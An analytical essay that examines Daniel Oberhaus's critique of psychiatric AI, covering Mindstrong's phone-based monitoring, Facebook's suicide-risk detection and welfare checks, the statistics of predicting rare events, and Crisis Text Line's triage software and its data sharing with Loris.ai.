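# Daniel Oberhaus on mental-health surveillance, suicide prediction and psychiatric monitoring by algorithm

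## Oberhaus's argument and the attempt to read mental health from phones

Psychiatrists diagnose mainly by listening to people and watching them. Since the early 2010s, researchers and technology companies have also tried to use data from people's ordinary use of phones, watches and online accounts. They have trained software to infer from this data who is depressed, who is about to relapse and who may be at risk of suicide. The book *The Silicon Shrink* (2025), by the science journalist and former Wired staff writer Daniel Oberhaus, argues against doing this now. Oberhaus calls machine learning that detects, diagnoses or treats mental disorders psychiatric AI, or PAI. Chatbot therapists are the best-known kind, but in a June 2025 interview (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 822 transcript*, 2025), he called some of the other kinds "much more nefarious". His thesis, as he put it there, is that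 "we don't understand mental disorders well enough to automate them at scale".

*The Silicon Shrink* has its origin in the death of Oberhaus's sister Paige. In a review of the book, Drayson (2025) recounts that she died by suicide about ten years earlier and that Oberhaus found a note among her belongings. She had drawn a pile of diagnoses and traumatic events, the suspected causes of her illness, and had written beside it "NO ONE KNOWS WHAT THIS IS". She also left behind her digital data. Oberhaus asks whether an algorithm reading that data could have prompted help in time and, separately, whether she would have wanted it to. Most of his argument concerns the first question, and it begins with what psychiatrists can and cannot measure.

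### Diagnosis without a test

A biomarker is a measurable biological sign of whether a disease is present. In SecureTalk's *AI Therapy*, a February 2025 interview, Oberhaus said that psychiatry is the only field of medicine without a single biomarker for any disease it claims to treat. A few months later he told TWiT, more cautiously, that it has no undisputed one. Advocates of digital psychiatry concede most of this. Galatzer-Levy, Aranovich and Insel write in *Can Mental Health Care Become More Human by Becoming More Digital?* (2023) that no laboratory tests exist for bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or depression. *Digital Phenotyping*, a 2023 paper by the French psychiatrists and researchers Oudin, Maatoug and colleagues, likewise contrasts psychiatry with other disciplines on this point. Oberhaus is right about the disorders that phone-monitoring companies care about, but his absolute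 claim is slightly overstated. Neurologists diagnose migraine from what patients tell them, and psychiatry's own manual includes narcolepsy, one form of which a spinal-fluid test can identify.

American psychiatrists diagnose disorders using lists of symptoms in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, rather than tests. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, so two people can both qualify while sharing only one symptom. That rule allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) allow more than 600,000, according to figures from Oberhaus's book cited in Kirkus Reviews' *The Silicon Shrink*.

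Oberhaus told SecureTalk that the people who wrote the modern DSM wanted clinicians to agree with one another. Before the third edition came out in 1980, a patient could get different diagnoses from two psychiatrists. Checklists were meant to fix that by improving reliability (different clinicians reach the same answer), leaving validity (the answer picks out a real disease) for later. He thinks they failed even at reliability. His examples are PTSD, which entered the third edition after Vietnam veterans lobbied for a diagnosis that insurers would pay to treat, and homosexuality, which was removed after gay activists campaigned against its inclusion. (He dates the removal to the third edition, but the American Psychiatric Association voted for it in 1973.) He remarks that nobody could lobby cancer out of existence. The veterans' campaign shows that the committee had no biological test to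 support or overrule them, though PTSD may still describe something real.

He also cites the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main US government funder of psychiatric research, but overstates what it did. In 2013 Thomas Insel, then its director, announced a re-orientation of funding away from DSM categories and towards "research domain criteria", which describe people along dimensions instead of sorting them into diagnoses. He changed the priorities but did not forbid anyone to use the manual. Oberhaus told SecureTalk that in 2013 the institute stopped allowing DSM criteria as the basis of research projects. He came closer when he told TWiT that it would no longer fund studies that relied purely on them. The new criteria still require judgement because, as Oudin and colleagues point out, somebody has to decide where on a dimension illness begins.

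Oberhaus argues that nobody can tell whether a program that diagnoses depression from phone data is right, or train a better one, because psychiatrists don't agree on the diagnosis. He jokes that ten of them will give eleven answers. In an interview with SecureTalk, he contrasted this with a program that recognises cats in pictures. It might be right 98% of the time, and everyone can see which 2% it got wrong because people agree about what a cat is. More precise sensors don't solve the problem with depression. Oberhaus compares the effort to grafting physics onto astrology, where knowing the position of Saturn to six decimal places doesn't improve the horoscope.

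That comparison is harsher than his own position. Saturn has no effect on anybody's fortunes, whereas Oberhaus grants that behaviour is one dimension of mental disorder and that machines measure it well. A developer can also avoid the cat problem by dropping the diagnosis and predicting something that other people can check, such as a hospital admission or how the patient will rate her own sleep next week. The argument from weak categories therefore seems much stronger against software that diagnoses a stranger with depression than against software that alerts a clinic when one of its patients has stopped sleeping.

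### The gap between appointments

Nobody in this dispute thinks psychiatry is doing well. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues write that Americans with serious mental illness die twenty-three years earlier than other people. Insel, who ran NIMH from 2002 to 2015, told Wired in 2017 that his time there, and some $20 billion, had not "moved the needle" on suicide, hospital admissions or recovery, a remark quoted in *Mental Health at NIH*. Oberhaus goes further, and told SecureTalk that psychiatry is the only field of medicine in which patients' outcomes have got markedly worse over the past few decades. He pointed to record rates of suicide, youth depression and overdose deaths.

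Those figures cover whole populations and change with the drug supply, the availability of guns and the number of people who get no treatment at all, so they cannot show that treated patients fare worse than they used to. He had also just said that diagnoses are probably rising because of how psychiatrists define disorders. If so, the depression figure is poor evidence of more illness. Insel's version, that a great deal of money bought no visible improvement, is easier to defend.

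Researchers who favour monitoring start from the same failure and attribute it partly to how little clinicians see. An outpatient might spend an hour a week with a therapist, who then relies on the patient's memory of the other days. *Passive Mobile Self-tracking of Mental Health by Veterans With Serious Mental Illness*, a 2022 study protocol, is based on the premise that clinicians generally have little or no awareness of relapses as they happen. These researchers propose digital phenotyping, a term that dates from 2015 and means inferring a person's mental state from data that their devices produce. Some of these data are active, such as a patient's answers to a questionnaire on the phone. The rest, which Oberhaus calls digital exhaust, are passive by-products of using a device, such as typing speed, movement, call records and the hours when the screen is lit.

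Galatzer-Levy and colleagues want something like a car's "check engine" light. Their example is Anna, a teacher with depression and an opiate addiction, who noticed that bad nights and fewer conversations often came before a worse mood and a stronger urge to use. Software that compared Anna with her own past could detect this pattern without a theory of what depression is, so their proposal is a fair reply to the cat argument. Oudin and colleagues add that bipolar disorder goes undiagnosed for an average of eight years in France, and that monitoring could help where clinics are hard to reach. However, they expect passive data to be useful mainly in combination with active data.

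Galatzer-Levy and two colleagues also describe a randomised trial, co-authored by Aranovich, of a phone program for depression that sensed patients' behaviour and chose therapeutic material to match. Patients who used it improved significantly more than those who got their usual treatment. But the trial compared the whole package with usual treatment, so the gain may have come from the extra therapy and not from the sensing. The three write that all the investment in digital tools has "not yet" affected the health of the population.

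Oberhaus told TWiT that he is all for reading mental health from phones if it works, and Drayson notes that Oberhaus's book cites phone studies with promising results on depression. But Oberhaus objects that companies sell the technology before showing that it works. In both interviews he returns to one company, Mindstrong.

### Mindstrong

In 2012, Paul Dagum came up with the idea of measuring people through their ordinary phone use, and two years later he founded Mindstrong, according to STAT's *What happened to Mindstrong's 'smoke alarm' for mental health* (2023). Insel joined in 2017 from Verily, Google's sister company, and took the title of co-founder, although MobiHealthNews reported that he had played no part in the founding. Mindstrong pitched its technology as a "smoke alarm" for serious mental illness.

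The app ran in the background on Android phones. Yang, Knights and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions*, all of them at Mindstrong, describe what it logged: taps, scrolls, the screen going on and off, switches between apps, and the timing of each event to the millisecond. For typing it noted which side of the keyboard a character came from and not the character itself. From this stream they computed five measures:

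- the number of different apps a patient used in an hour
- how evenly the patient spread time among those apps
- phone use between midnight and six in the morning
- the length of a session, from screen on to screen off
- the time between one keystroke and the next

Mindstrong published little about how well any of this worked. Dagum's *Digital biomarkers of cognitive function* (2018) compared a week of phone use with the test scores of 27 people aged 18 to 34 and found high correlations for memory, language and intelligence. The tests measured cognition, not mood, and 27 people is a very small sample for a method that searches through many possible signals. KQED's *New smartphone app aims to monitor your mental health* reported in the same period that Mindstrong's website described five completed clinical trials, but that the company had not published results from any of them.

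The paper by Yang and colleagues appeared on 22 February 2023, the same month Mindstrong disclosed that it would lay off most of its staff. It covers 142 patients who rated their low mood and loss of interest every 60 days. Patients reported less interest in things when they used fewer apps than was normal for them, and lower mood when they typed more slowly than usual. Patients whose sessions were shorter than other people's also tended to report lower mood. These three links came from up to twenty comparisons, because the researchers tested five measures, both within and between patients, against two symptoms. About one in twenty would be expected to pass by chance, and the link with slow typing only just reached the usual threshold (P = 0.047). The researchers had also picked the patients who filled in their questionnaires most faithfully. The results don't show how often the phone measures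 would detect worse symptoms or how often they would raise a false alarm.

Oberhaus told SecureTalk that Mindstrong never really published data showing that its product was effective, which is correct as worded. He is less precise about its funding, which he puts at $100 million, and on TWiT he called Mindstrong the best-capitalised startup in history. Axios' *'Natural consolidator' SonderMind buys Mindstrong assets* (2023) gives a total of $160 million, of which $100 million was a single round, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues mention several digital mental-health companies worth over $1 billion each. Mindstrong halted its services in March 2023. SonderMind, a company that matches people with therapists, bought the technology and, as MedTech Dive reported, hired some of the engineers.

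Oberhaus told TWiT that Mindstrong never explained its closure, but that "presumably it's not because of how well it worked". Mindstrong also declined to comment to STAT. Ravindranath (2023), the STAT reporter who investigated the collapse, interviewed ten former employees, including founders. Many had felt intense pressure, including from investors, to sell a product they did not think was ready. Dagum told her that he had spent too much time on the road when he should have been in the lab. Insel, who had left in 2019, said that the idea might have been right "but the execution was not", according to an extract from the investigation in Mad in America's *How Mindstrong's Rush to Roll Out a 'Smoke Alarm' for Mental Illness*.

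Founders have an obvious reason to blame the execution. Funding for digital health was also falling steeply at the time, so the closure by itself is weak evidence about the science. It is probably more telling that Mindstrong had become an ordinary therapy service, conducted largely by text message, before it closed. A company with a working alarm and $160 million would presumably have sold the alarm. Oberhaus's inference therefore looks sound about the product, but it doesn't extend to the method, which other researchers have continued to study, in one case with Mindstrong's own app.

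### A larger test of the app

Short, An and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma*, used it to study people who had come to 27 US emergency departments between 2017 and 2020, most of them after car crashes. The analysis included 1,072 of the 3,445 people who enrolled. Over eight weeks, participants answered short questionnaires on ten kinds of symptom, from pain to nightmares, while the app turned their typing and scrolling into 943 variables. The researchers scored each symptom separately instead of using DSM diagnoses. To guard against chance findings, they looked for links in one half of the data and checked them in the other.

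Some links survived. People who typed more slowly tended to have more pain, mental fatigue and intrusive reliving of trauma, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.25 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.25 means that typing speed accounts for about 6% of the variation in the symptom. Suppose a clinic flagged the slowest-typing tenth of its patients to find the tenth in most pain. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 19 of every 100 patients flagged would be in that most-pain group, compared with 10 if the clinic picked patients at random. That 19% is the positive predictive value, the share of people flagged by a test who have the outcome.

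A warning system has to detect change, but the correlations between changes in phone behaviour and changes in symptoms were much smaller, from 0.02 to 0.10. Depression and anxiety were among the ten domains, yet Short and colleagues list no link with either in their summary of results. They are more hopeful about the findings and suggest that keystrokes may help identify people who need care. Perhaps they could, in combination with other signals. But the team checked its results on the other half of the same cohort, so the study leaves open whether the links would hold in a different population. It also could not cover iPhone owners, who were able to refuse the keystroke recording and so provided no data.

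*A Review on Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics as a Digital Biomarker*, from 2023, similarly concludes that the wider field is promising but not ready to replace an expert's evaluation. Work continues on a larger scale. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a 2024 overview, reports that an international schizophrenia research programme now uses mindLAMP, an open-source app that combines questionnaires, cognitive tests and passive data.

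### From patients to everyone

Oberhaus argues that because nobody knows which signals matter, developers end up "hoovering up everything" and looking for whatever matches. The 943 variables are a fair example. Another, from the same paper, is that the app also collected the words participants typed, even though Oberhaus says the method was appealing because the words did not matter. He told TWiT that monitoring also has to run around the clock, because a crisis may come when nobody is looking.

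Even then, a phone misses a good deal. Sideri and van Dijk (2025), in *The techno-politics of computing the mind*, followed a research team that was trying to build a relapse-warning system. What the team left out as the work went on included less motivated patients, what clinicians learn from patients' own accounts, and social and economic circumstances that affect mental health, such as an eviction, which can't be identified from scrolling speed.

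Project Seabreeze would extend the monitoring beyond patients. In this project, which Nagy (2024) discusses in *Big Bad Feelings*, Apple and the University of California, Los Angeles, aim to diagnose latent depression from data that iPhones and Apple Watches collect passively. Latent depression is, more or less by definition, depression in people who have not gone to a doctor about it. Oberhaus calls diagnosing and treating people through their use of such devices swipe psychiatry. He calls the trade that grows up around it the psychiatric surveillance economy, by which he means the collection and commercial use of data about people's mental states, well beyond the clinic. He takes the idea from Shoshana Zuboff's work on surveillance capitalism. He adds that HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information, applies to therapists but not to most of the apps.

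This step is loose, because not knowing which signals matter gives researchers a reason to collect a lot of data from some people but doesn't oblige anyone to monitor the public. Short and colleagues recorded adults who had given informed consent and received $30 for installing the app. More plausibly, monitoring spreads to everyone else because the devices are already in place and monitoring one more person costs almost nothing. Oberhaus can still point to the spread itself, since he told TWiT that suicide-detection software already runs in schools, colleges, government institutions and offices.

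Oberhaus thinks this leads to what he calls the algorithmic asylum, a society where psychiatric monitoring is everywhere and nobody can leave it. He told TWiT that nineteenth-century reformers tried to turn places of confinement into places of healing, and for a few decades they succeeded. But patients kept arriving, the staff could not cope, and the asylums went back to confining people. (He put the peak of the US asylum population in the 1930s and invited his hosts to check; it came in the mid-1950s.) He thinks well-meant monitoring could also turn into confinement.

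The analogy is weakest on the mechanism. Software doesn't run out of room as asylums did, but the people who answer its alerts can help only so many patients, and a system that flags far more than that would indeed be watching without treating. The analogy also blurs a difference in coercion. Asylums could legally lock people in, whereas a patient can delete an app, although Mindstrong's patients all had to deal with the consent form before they enrolled for care, when refusing is not easy. The analogy fits much better where people did not choose to install the monitoring, as with a pupil on a school laptop, an employee on an office computer, or someone who posts on a social network that scans for signs of suicide by default.

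## Facebook's suicide-risk detection

Facebook scans its users' posts for signs of suicide risk. Oberhaus told TWiT that if you are an American who uses the site, a suicide algorithm is "monitoring you too", and that nobody knows whether it works because the company doesn't publish the data. He also said that the European Union had banned it on privacy grounds. He is right that users do not choose the monitoring. *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role*, published in The New York Times at the end of 2018, reported that users could avoid it only by not posting or by deleting their accounts.

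### From a post to a police visit

For years, people could report a friend's worrying post, and Facebook's staff could send the friend details of a helpline. But Facebook (2018) explained that friends often reported these posts too late or not at all. After several people streamed their suicides on Facebook Live in early 2017, the company began using software to look for such posts itself. That November, Rosen (2017) announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that Facebook was extending the software beyond the United States. The software covers posts, the comments under them and live video.

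The engineers started with a list of keywords. It didn't work well, because people also say they want to kill themselves when they have too much homework. So they trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on posts that users had reported and Facebook's reviewers had judged. According to Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, the breakthrough came from reported posts that the reviewers had found harmless, since these were full of the exaggerations that the software had to ignore. The version that Facebook described in 2018 worked like this:

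1. The software splits a post into short chunks of text. A chunk that is commoner in posts expressing suicidal thoughts raises the score, and a chunk that is commoner in other posts lowers it. A separate classifier scores the comments.
2. Neural networks, which can match words by meaning, score the post and the comments again. One of them scores each comment separately, because people in imminent danger tend to get replies such as "Tell me where you are", while friends in less urgent cases write "I'm here for you".
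3. Another program combines these scores with the time of day, the day of the week, the number of reactions and similar details. Text accounts for about 80% of the result.
4. If the final score is high enough, the post goes to a trained reviewer, who also handles the posts that friends report.
5. The reviewer can do nothing, show the person helpline numbers and a prompt to contact a friend, or, if the danger seems imminent, have Facebook call the local emergency services.

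Such a call usually leads to a welfare check, a visit by police or other responders to someone they think is in danger. Rosen wrote that the reports the software marked as most urgent reached the authorities twice as fast as others. Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, said in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) that the company also used the software to work out where the person was. Facebook has not disclosed exactly how reviewers decide to make the call.

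### What Facebook has counted

Rosen reported that the software had prompted over 100 welfare checks in one month of 2017. Card put the total at over 1,000 by September 2018. Two months later, in a note later released by the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had helped responders reach around 3,500 people in the past year. Davis gave the same figure, about ten a day, and MPR News added that this excluded checks prompted by reports from other users. Either the pace rose steeply that autumn or Card's figure was well out of date.

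All these figures count how often Facebook sent for help, not how many of the people were in danger or what happened to them afterwards. Facebook told The New York Times that it did not find out what happened after it called the police, and gave privacy as the reason. It also refused to share the software's accuracy rate, and Davis argued that too much detail could let people "play games with the system". That is a reason to keep the scoring rules secret, but hardly one to withhold the share of visits that found somebody at risk.

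The New York Times obtained four police reports on Facebook's calls to police. In Rock Hill, South Carolina, a man was streaming a suicide attempt, and two other callers had been unable to tell the police where he was. Facebook's representative described the trees and a street sign in the video and gave the coordinates of his phone. Officers found him alive. In Mashpee, Massachusetts, Facebook called almost an hour after the police had first heard about a man's live stream, and by then he had died. In Macon, Georgia, officers had already found a teenager when Facebook called, and she survived. In Ohio, a woman had posted that she intended to kill herself when she got home. She told the officer who found her that she had no suicidal thoughts, but he said she had to go to hospital, in police custody if necessary.

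Four reports are too few to give a success rate, and the Ohio case is hard to judge because a denial to a police officer doesn't prove that the post wasn't serious. But the Rock Hill case is good evidence that Facebook can sometimes do what nobody else can. John Draper, who directed the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, told the newspaper that Facebook had "always been way ahead of the pack", although the non-profit that ran the Lifeline had taken money from the company. Facebook also has the advantage that people in distress already use it. Thomas Insel, who later worked on Mindstrong's "smoke alarm", told Scientific American that he doubted whether anything that required people to open an app would help much in a crisis.

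Within days of Rosen's announcement, a commentary in Fortune (2017) called for a controlled trial and for long-term studies of whether suicidal people would stop reaching out online for fear of discovery. Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, doesn't appear to have published either. On its *Suicide prevention* page, Meta says that welfare checks "have saved lives" but gives no figures. Oberhaus's complaint about missing data therefore still holds.

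Health services have done somewhat better. The US Department of Veterans Affairs scans medical records for patients at high risk and offers them appointments, and The New York Times reported preliminary findings of fewer deaths among veterans in the programme than among others. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*, Mason Marks, a doctor and health-law scholar, separates medical prediction of this kind from prediction by technology companies. He wrote in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018) that federal privacy and research rules cover medical prediction, while prediction by technology companies is "essentially unregulated". He thinks Facebook is practising medicine and that regulators should make it produce evidence of safety and effectiveness. A Facebook spokeswoman denied that the company's programme amounts to health screening.

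### The supposed European ban

Facebook excluded the EU from its suicide-risk detection from the start. Rosen's announcement left the EU out "at present", and Facebook's *Taking More Steps To Keep The People Who Use Instagram Safe* (2019) cited "important legal considerations under EU law". In early 2019 the company took its plan for the EU to the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator there. Facebook wanted to scan posts on Facebook and Instagram and pass the details of users at risk to police and voluntary organisations.

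EU law gives special protection to health data, and Facebook proposed to rely on an exemption for processing in the public interest. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), the regulator raised concerns about the legal basis and the safeguards, and suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities before going ahead. Newstalk reported that Helen Dixon, the commissioner, said Facebook had not yet consulted them. The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* (2021) described the plan as "paused", and Dixon told the outlet that Facebook had accepted her view.

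Facebook held the system back on its own reading of the law, and from 2019 the regulator's doubts kept it from going further, so "banned" is wrong. Oberhaus is also mistaken if he means that nobody scans posts in the EU. In November 2020, *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) announced that software would begin scanning in the EU for posts about suicide and self-harm that probably broke the rules. The software could make these posts harder to find, or delete them when it rated a violation very likely, but it could not send them to a human reviewer. The regulator had no significant concerns about this version as long as Facebook used it only to moderate content.

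This compromise protected other users from the post but did little for the person who wrote it. On its page, Meta quotes Daniel Reidenberg, who runs the suicide-prevention charity Save.org, as saying that when people share their pain and the post is then removed, "we've missed a chance to save someone's life". Meta moved away from the compromise in Britain in April 2022, when it began sending what the software found there to reviewers, who could call the emergency services. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote at the time that this was the practice everywhere outside the EU. Meta now says on its page only that the technology helps it reach people "in many countries".

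### Why rare events are hard to predict

Oberhaus's argument that psychiatrists cannot agree on diagnoses has less force here, because a suicide attempt is an event that other people can confirm. Facebook gave up some of that advantage by training its classifiers on reviewers' opinions of posts rather than on what later happened to the people who wrote them. If the reviewers consistently misjudge some kind of post, software trained on their decisions will probably repeat the mistake. Even software trained on real outcomes would still face the problem that attempts are rare.

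An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose a site has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 will attempt suicide in the period. Its software catches 80% of those 100 (the test's sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everybody else (its specificity). It then flags 80 people who will attempt suicide and 9,999 who won't. The positive predictive value is 80 out of 10,079, or about 0.8%. Catching all 100 would raise it only to 1%, because nearly all the errors come from the huge number of people who were never at risk. Better specificity helps much more:

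| Specificity | People flagged who will attempt suicide | People flagged who won't | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 80 | about 1,000 | 7% |
| 99.99% | 80 | about 100 | 44% |

Published algorithms do worse than the first row. Spittal and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies that checked predictions against suicides and hospital-treated self-harm. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. Software at the top of both ranges would flag about 50,000 people on the imaginary site and be right about 82 of them, or roughly one in 600. The team estimates a positive predictive value of 0.1% in populations where suicidal behaviour is rare, compared with 6% to 17% in the studies' own samples. According to Scimex's *AI tools fall short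 in predicting suicide, study finds* (2025), they conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate to be useful for screening or for deciding who should get help first.

A flag is more likely to be correct in groups where suicide attempts are more common. *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents*, a national study from 2026, reports positive predictive values of 23% to 27%. Those results imply that about 2.7% of the adolescents had attempted suicide, 270 times the rate in the invented example. The models still missed about two-thirds of the attempts.

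Facebook's figure could be better than any of these because Facebook scores posts, and someone who has just written that she intends to die tonight is at far higher risk than the average user. A live stream of an attempt hardly requires prediction, and three of the four police reports involved such streams. The reviewers also act as a second test. If they kept 90% of the real cases in the first row of the table and dismissed 95% of the false ones, 72 real cases and about 500 false ones would remain, and the positive predictive value would rise from 0.8% to about 13%.

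That assumes very good reviewers, working from much the same information as the software. In his 2018 note, Zuckerberg admitted that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. He gave no separate rate for suicide. Facebook could replace this guesswork with a measured figure if it followed up even a sample of its calls.

### The cost of a false alarm

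Whether 0.8% or 13% is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. At 0.8%, Facebook would show a helpline number to 126 people to reach one who will attempt suicide, and the other 125 would lose a few seconds. Sending the police to 126 homes would be riskier. Mental-health experts told The New York Times that such visits could lead to forced psychiatric evaluations, arrests or shootings, and could even set off a suicide.

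False alarms happened before Facebook began using software to detect suicide risk. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes how Alicia Raimundo posted song lyrics while staying in New York, and an acquaintance reported the post as suicidal. Police officers came to her hotel room and stayed for two hours. She had attempted suicide years before but was not struggling that day. Software can make the same mistake far more often than a person can because it scans everybody's posts.

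Users who fear a police visit might also stop talking openly about suicide, Marks told MPR News. If so, the system would lose the posts it depends on, and the users' friends would no longer see them. There is limited evidence for this. Megan Moreno, who studies young people's use of social media, told Scientific American that people sometimes block friends who report their posts, which makes those friends less likely to report again.

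Facebook's reply is that a missed case may mean a death. Its spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company had decided to "err on the side of" getting people help quickly. If a false alarm causes an unpleasant evening and a missed case leads to a death, a great many false alarms would be worth accepting, provided the police visits work. If visits prevented half of the attempts police were sent to, it would take about 250 visits to prevent one attempt using the software in the first row. If they prevented none, the visits would do only harm. Moreno said there was little evidence that even suicide hotlines save lives.

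The reply is convincing for a man streaming an attempt, because responders know what they will find and waiting is plainly worse, but it is much less convincing for someone whose post merely resembles other people's. Somebody at the company still has to choose the score at which a post goes to a reviewer, and nobody can determine from data alone how many unwanted visits are justified to prevent one death. The philosophers Kennedy and Ramirez argue that suicide prediction involves moral judgements "all the way down", and that any algorithm imposes on its users a view of suicide that people can reasonably dispute.

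### Alerts to parents and the police

Meta still runs the system on Facebook and Instagram, including live video, and its reviewers still ask emergency services to make welfare checks. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned in the MPR News report that monitoring tends to start with something everybody agrees is terrible and then broaden. Meta's suicide detection has broadened from what people post to what they search for and what they tell a chatbot.

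In February 2026, Instagram said it would begin alerting parents when a teenager repeatedly searched for suicide or self-harm terms within a short period. According to RED FM's *Instagram to alert parents if teens repeatedly search self-harm content* (2026), the alerts would start in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia, and only for families enrolled in an optional supervision feature. Instagram already blocked these searches and showed a helpline instead. Meta also says it trains its chatbots to recognise when someone may be considering suicide and to direct them to crisis lines and professional organisations.

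OpenAI has had to make similar decisions about ChatGPT, where people write in private. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had some 800 million weekly users, so this was more than a million people a week, far too many for the police to visit. In August, OpenAI had said that it might refer threats against other people to the police but was not referring cases of self-harm, because the conversations are so private.

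OpenAI made an exception for teenagers. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls under which trained staff review signs of acute distress in a teenager's linked account and can notify the parents. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would contact the authorities if a user under 18 was in imminent danger and it could not reach the parents.

An alert to a parent or friend avoids the dangers of a police visit, but whether it helps depends on who receives it. *Social Media Suicide Watch Privacy vs. Beneficence*, a 2025 bioethics article, considers two deaths. Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, had shown signs of her worsening state on Twitter, and an algorithm that warned people she trusted might have helped her. Conrad Roy, an American, died in 2014 after his girlfriend encouraged him by text message to end his life. A system that alerted the person closest to him might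 well have alerted his girlfriend. Parental alerts carry the same risk when the parent who set up the supervision is the person the teenager fears.

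## Crisis Text Line and the data it shared with Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line is an American non-profit whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress, free and at any hour. These people have asked for help, unlike the Facebook users whose posts software scans by default. The service opened in 2013 and had handled over 12 million conversations in the United States by August 2026, according to Crisis Text Line (2026). Most of the texters are under 25. Oberhaus praises the software that decides whom the volunteers answer first, but he condemns the organisation's decision to let a company called Loris.ai use the conversations to develop customer-service software.

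### Who gets answered first

When more people write than volunteers can answer, many services reply in order of arrival, so an urgent message can wait behind a dozen less urgent ones, as *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* points out. In 2020 the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline answered only about 30% of its chats and 56% of its texts.

Crisis Text Line sorts its queue by urgency, as a hospital emergency room does. It told Caring Magazine that its software reads a texter's first three messages and, if they suggest an imminent risk of suicide, labels the texter "code orange" and moves them to the front.

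Engineers trained the software on the opening messages of past conversations and the risk rating that the volunteer gave each texter at the end. They measured how strongly each feature of the messages correlated with a high rating. Suppose volunteers rate 10% of all texters as high-risk, but 40% of those who use a certain word. Texters who use that word are four times as likely as texters overall to be rated high-risk, so the word raises the score. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that many words were better signs of high risk than "suicide" on its own.

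Oberhaus told SecureTalk that the triage was "very, very effective" at getting help to people in time. The published evidence comes almost entirely from Crisis Text Line. Its *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports 90.2% accuracy for a redesigned version, which raised 52% fewer false alarms than its predecessor and missed 13% fewer high-risk texters in a test on more than 45,000 new conversations. Accuracy alone means little, because if one texter in ten were at imminent risk, software that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate. The fall in errors is better evidence, and so is the average wait of 39 seconds for high-risk texters when traffic rose fourfold in the two days after an election.

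Triage has also worked elsewhere. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that a similar tool at another service cut waits from ten hours to under ten minutes. It is much less clear how many lives this saves. Crisis Text Line's software, like Facebook's, learned from people's judgements rather than outcomes, which the organisation often doesn't know. The technology scholar danah boyd, a founding board member, writes in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022) that emergency responders don't necessarily tell the organisation whether someone survived the night. She adds that the signals in opening messages can be biased. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a research review, found that text-based crisis services tend to reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour, which is evidence that the conversations help but doesn't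 show that reordering the queue does.

So "effective" is fair if it means people in danger get a quicker answer. Most of the objections to Facebook's system also don't apply to this triage, because a false alarm only moves someone up a queue she chose to join. A welfare check comes later, and only if a supervisor decides the danger is immediate. The software also doesn't have to diagnose anyone.

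### From "never ever ever" to a licence

In 2016, as Crisis Text Line prepared to share conversations with academics, its website promised that it would not allow commercial use: "Never ever ever." Timothy Reierson, a former volunteer, reports in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* that the promise had disappeared from the site by 29 July 2017 (Reierson, 2024).

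The board wanted a steadier income than donations. As boyd tells it, insurers and others wanted the data, but the board refused to sell it outright. Volunteers kept saying their training helped them at work, and Nancy Lublin, the founder and chief executive, proposed selling similar training to companies. The board let her start a separate business. Crisis Text Line kept a significant share of it and the right to a seat on its board.

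That business, Loris.ai, was created on 16 November 2017. On 10 January 2018 it received a licence to use Crisis Text Line's conversations with identifying details removed. Lublin was chief executive of both organisations, though the non-profit's board had debated and approved the plan. By March, Loris was offering a trial version of its customer-service software and advertising its access to a "large sentiment-rich data corpus". According to boyd, the board had rejected any plan that gave Loris full access to the non-profit's systems, but allowed it controlled access to scrubbed conversations for building models. It is unclear how many conversations Loris used.

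Crisis Text Line says Loris last accessed the data at the beginning of 2020. That June, the non-profit's staff raised grave concerns with the board about how the organisation was run. The leadership changed, and boyd took over as chair. Data practices were among the complaints but not the main ones. The board froze the agreement with Loris, intending to reconsider it in 2022.

Politico was the first to report the arrangement, on Friday, 28 January 2022. Crisis Text Line's first defence, *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, said that Loris was the only for-profit partner to which the organisation had given scrubbed conversations. On Monday, Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, asked Crisis Text Line to stop sharing the data. It announced the end of the sharing that evening, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention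 hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. In March, Carr asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate how the service obtained consent.

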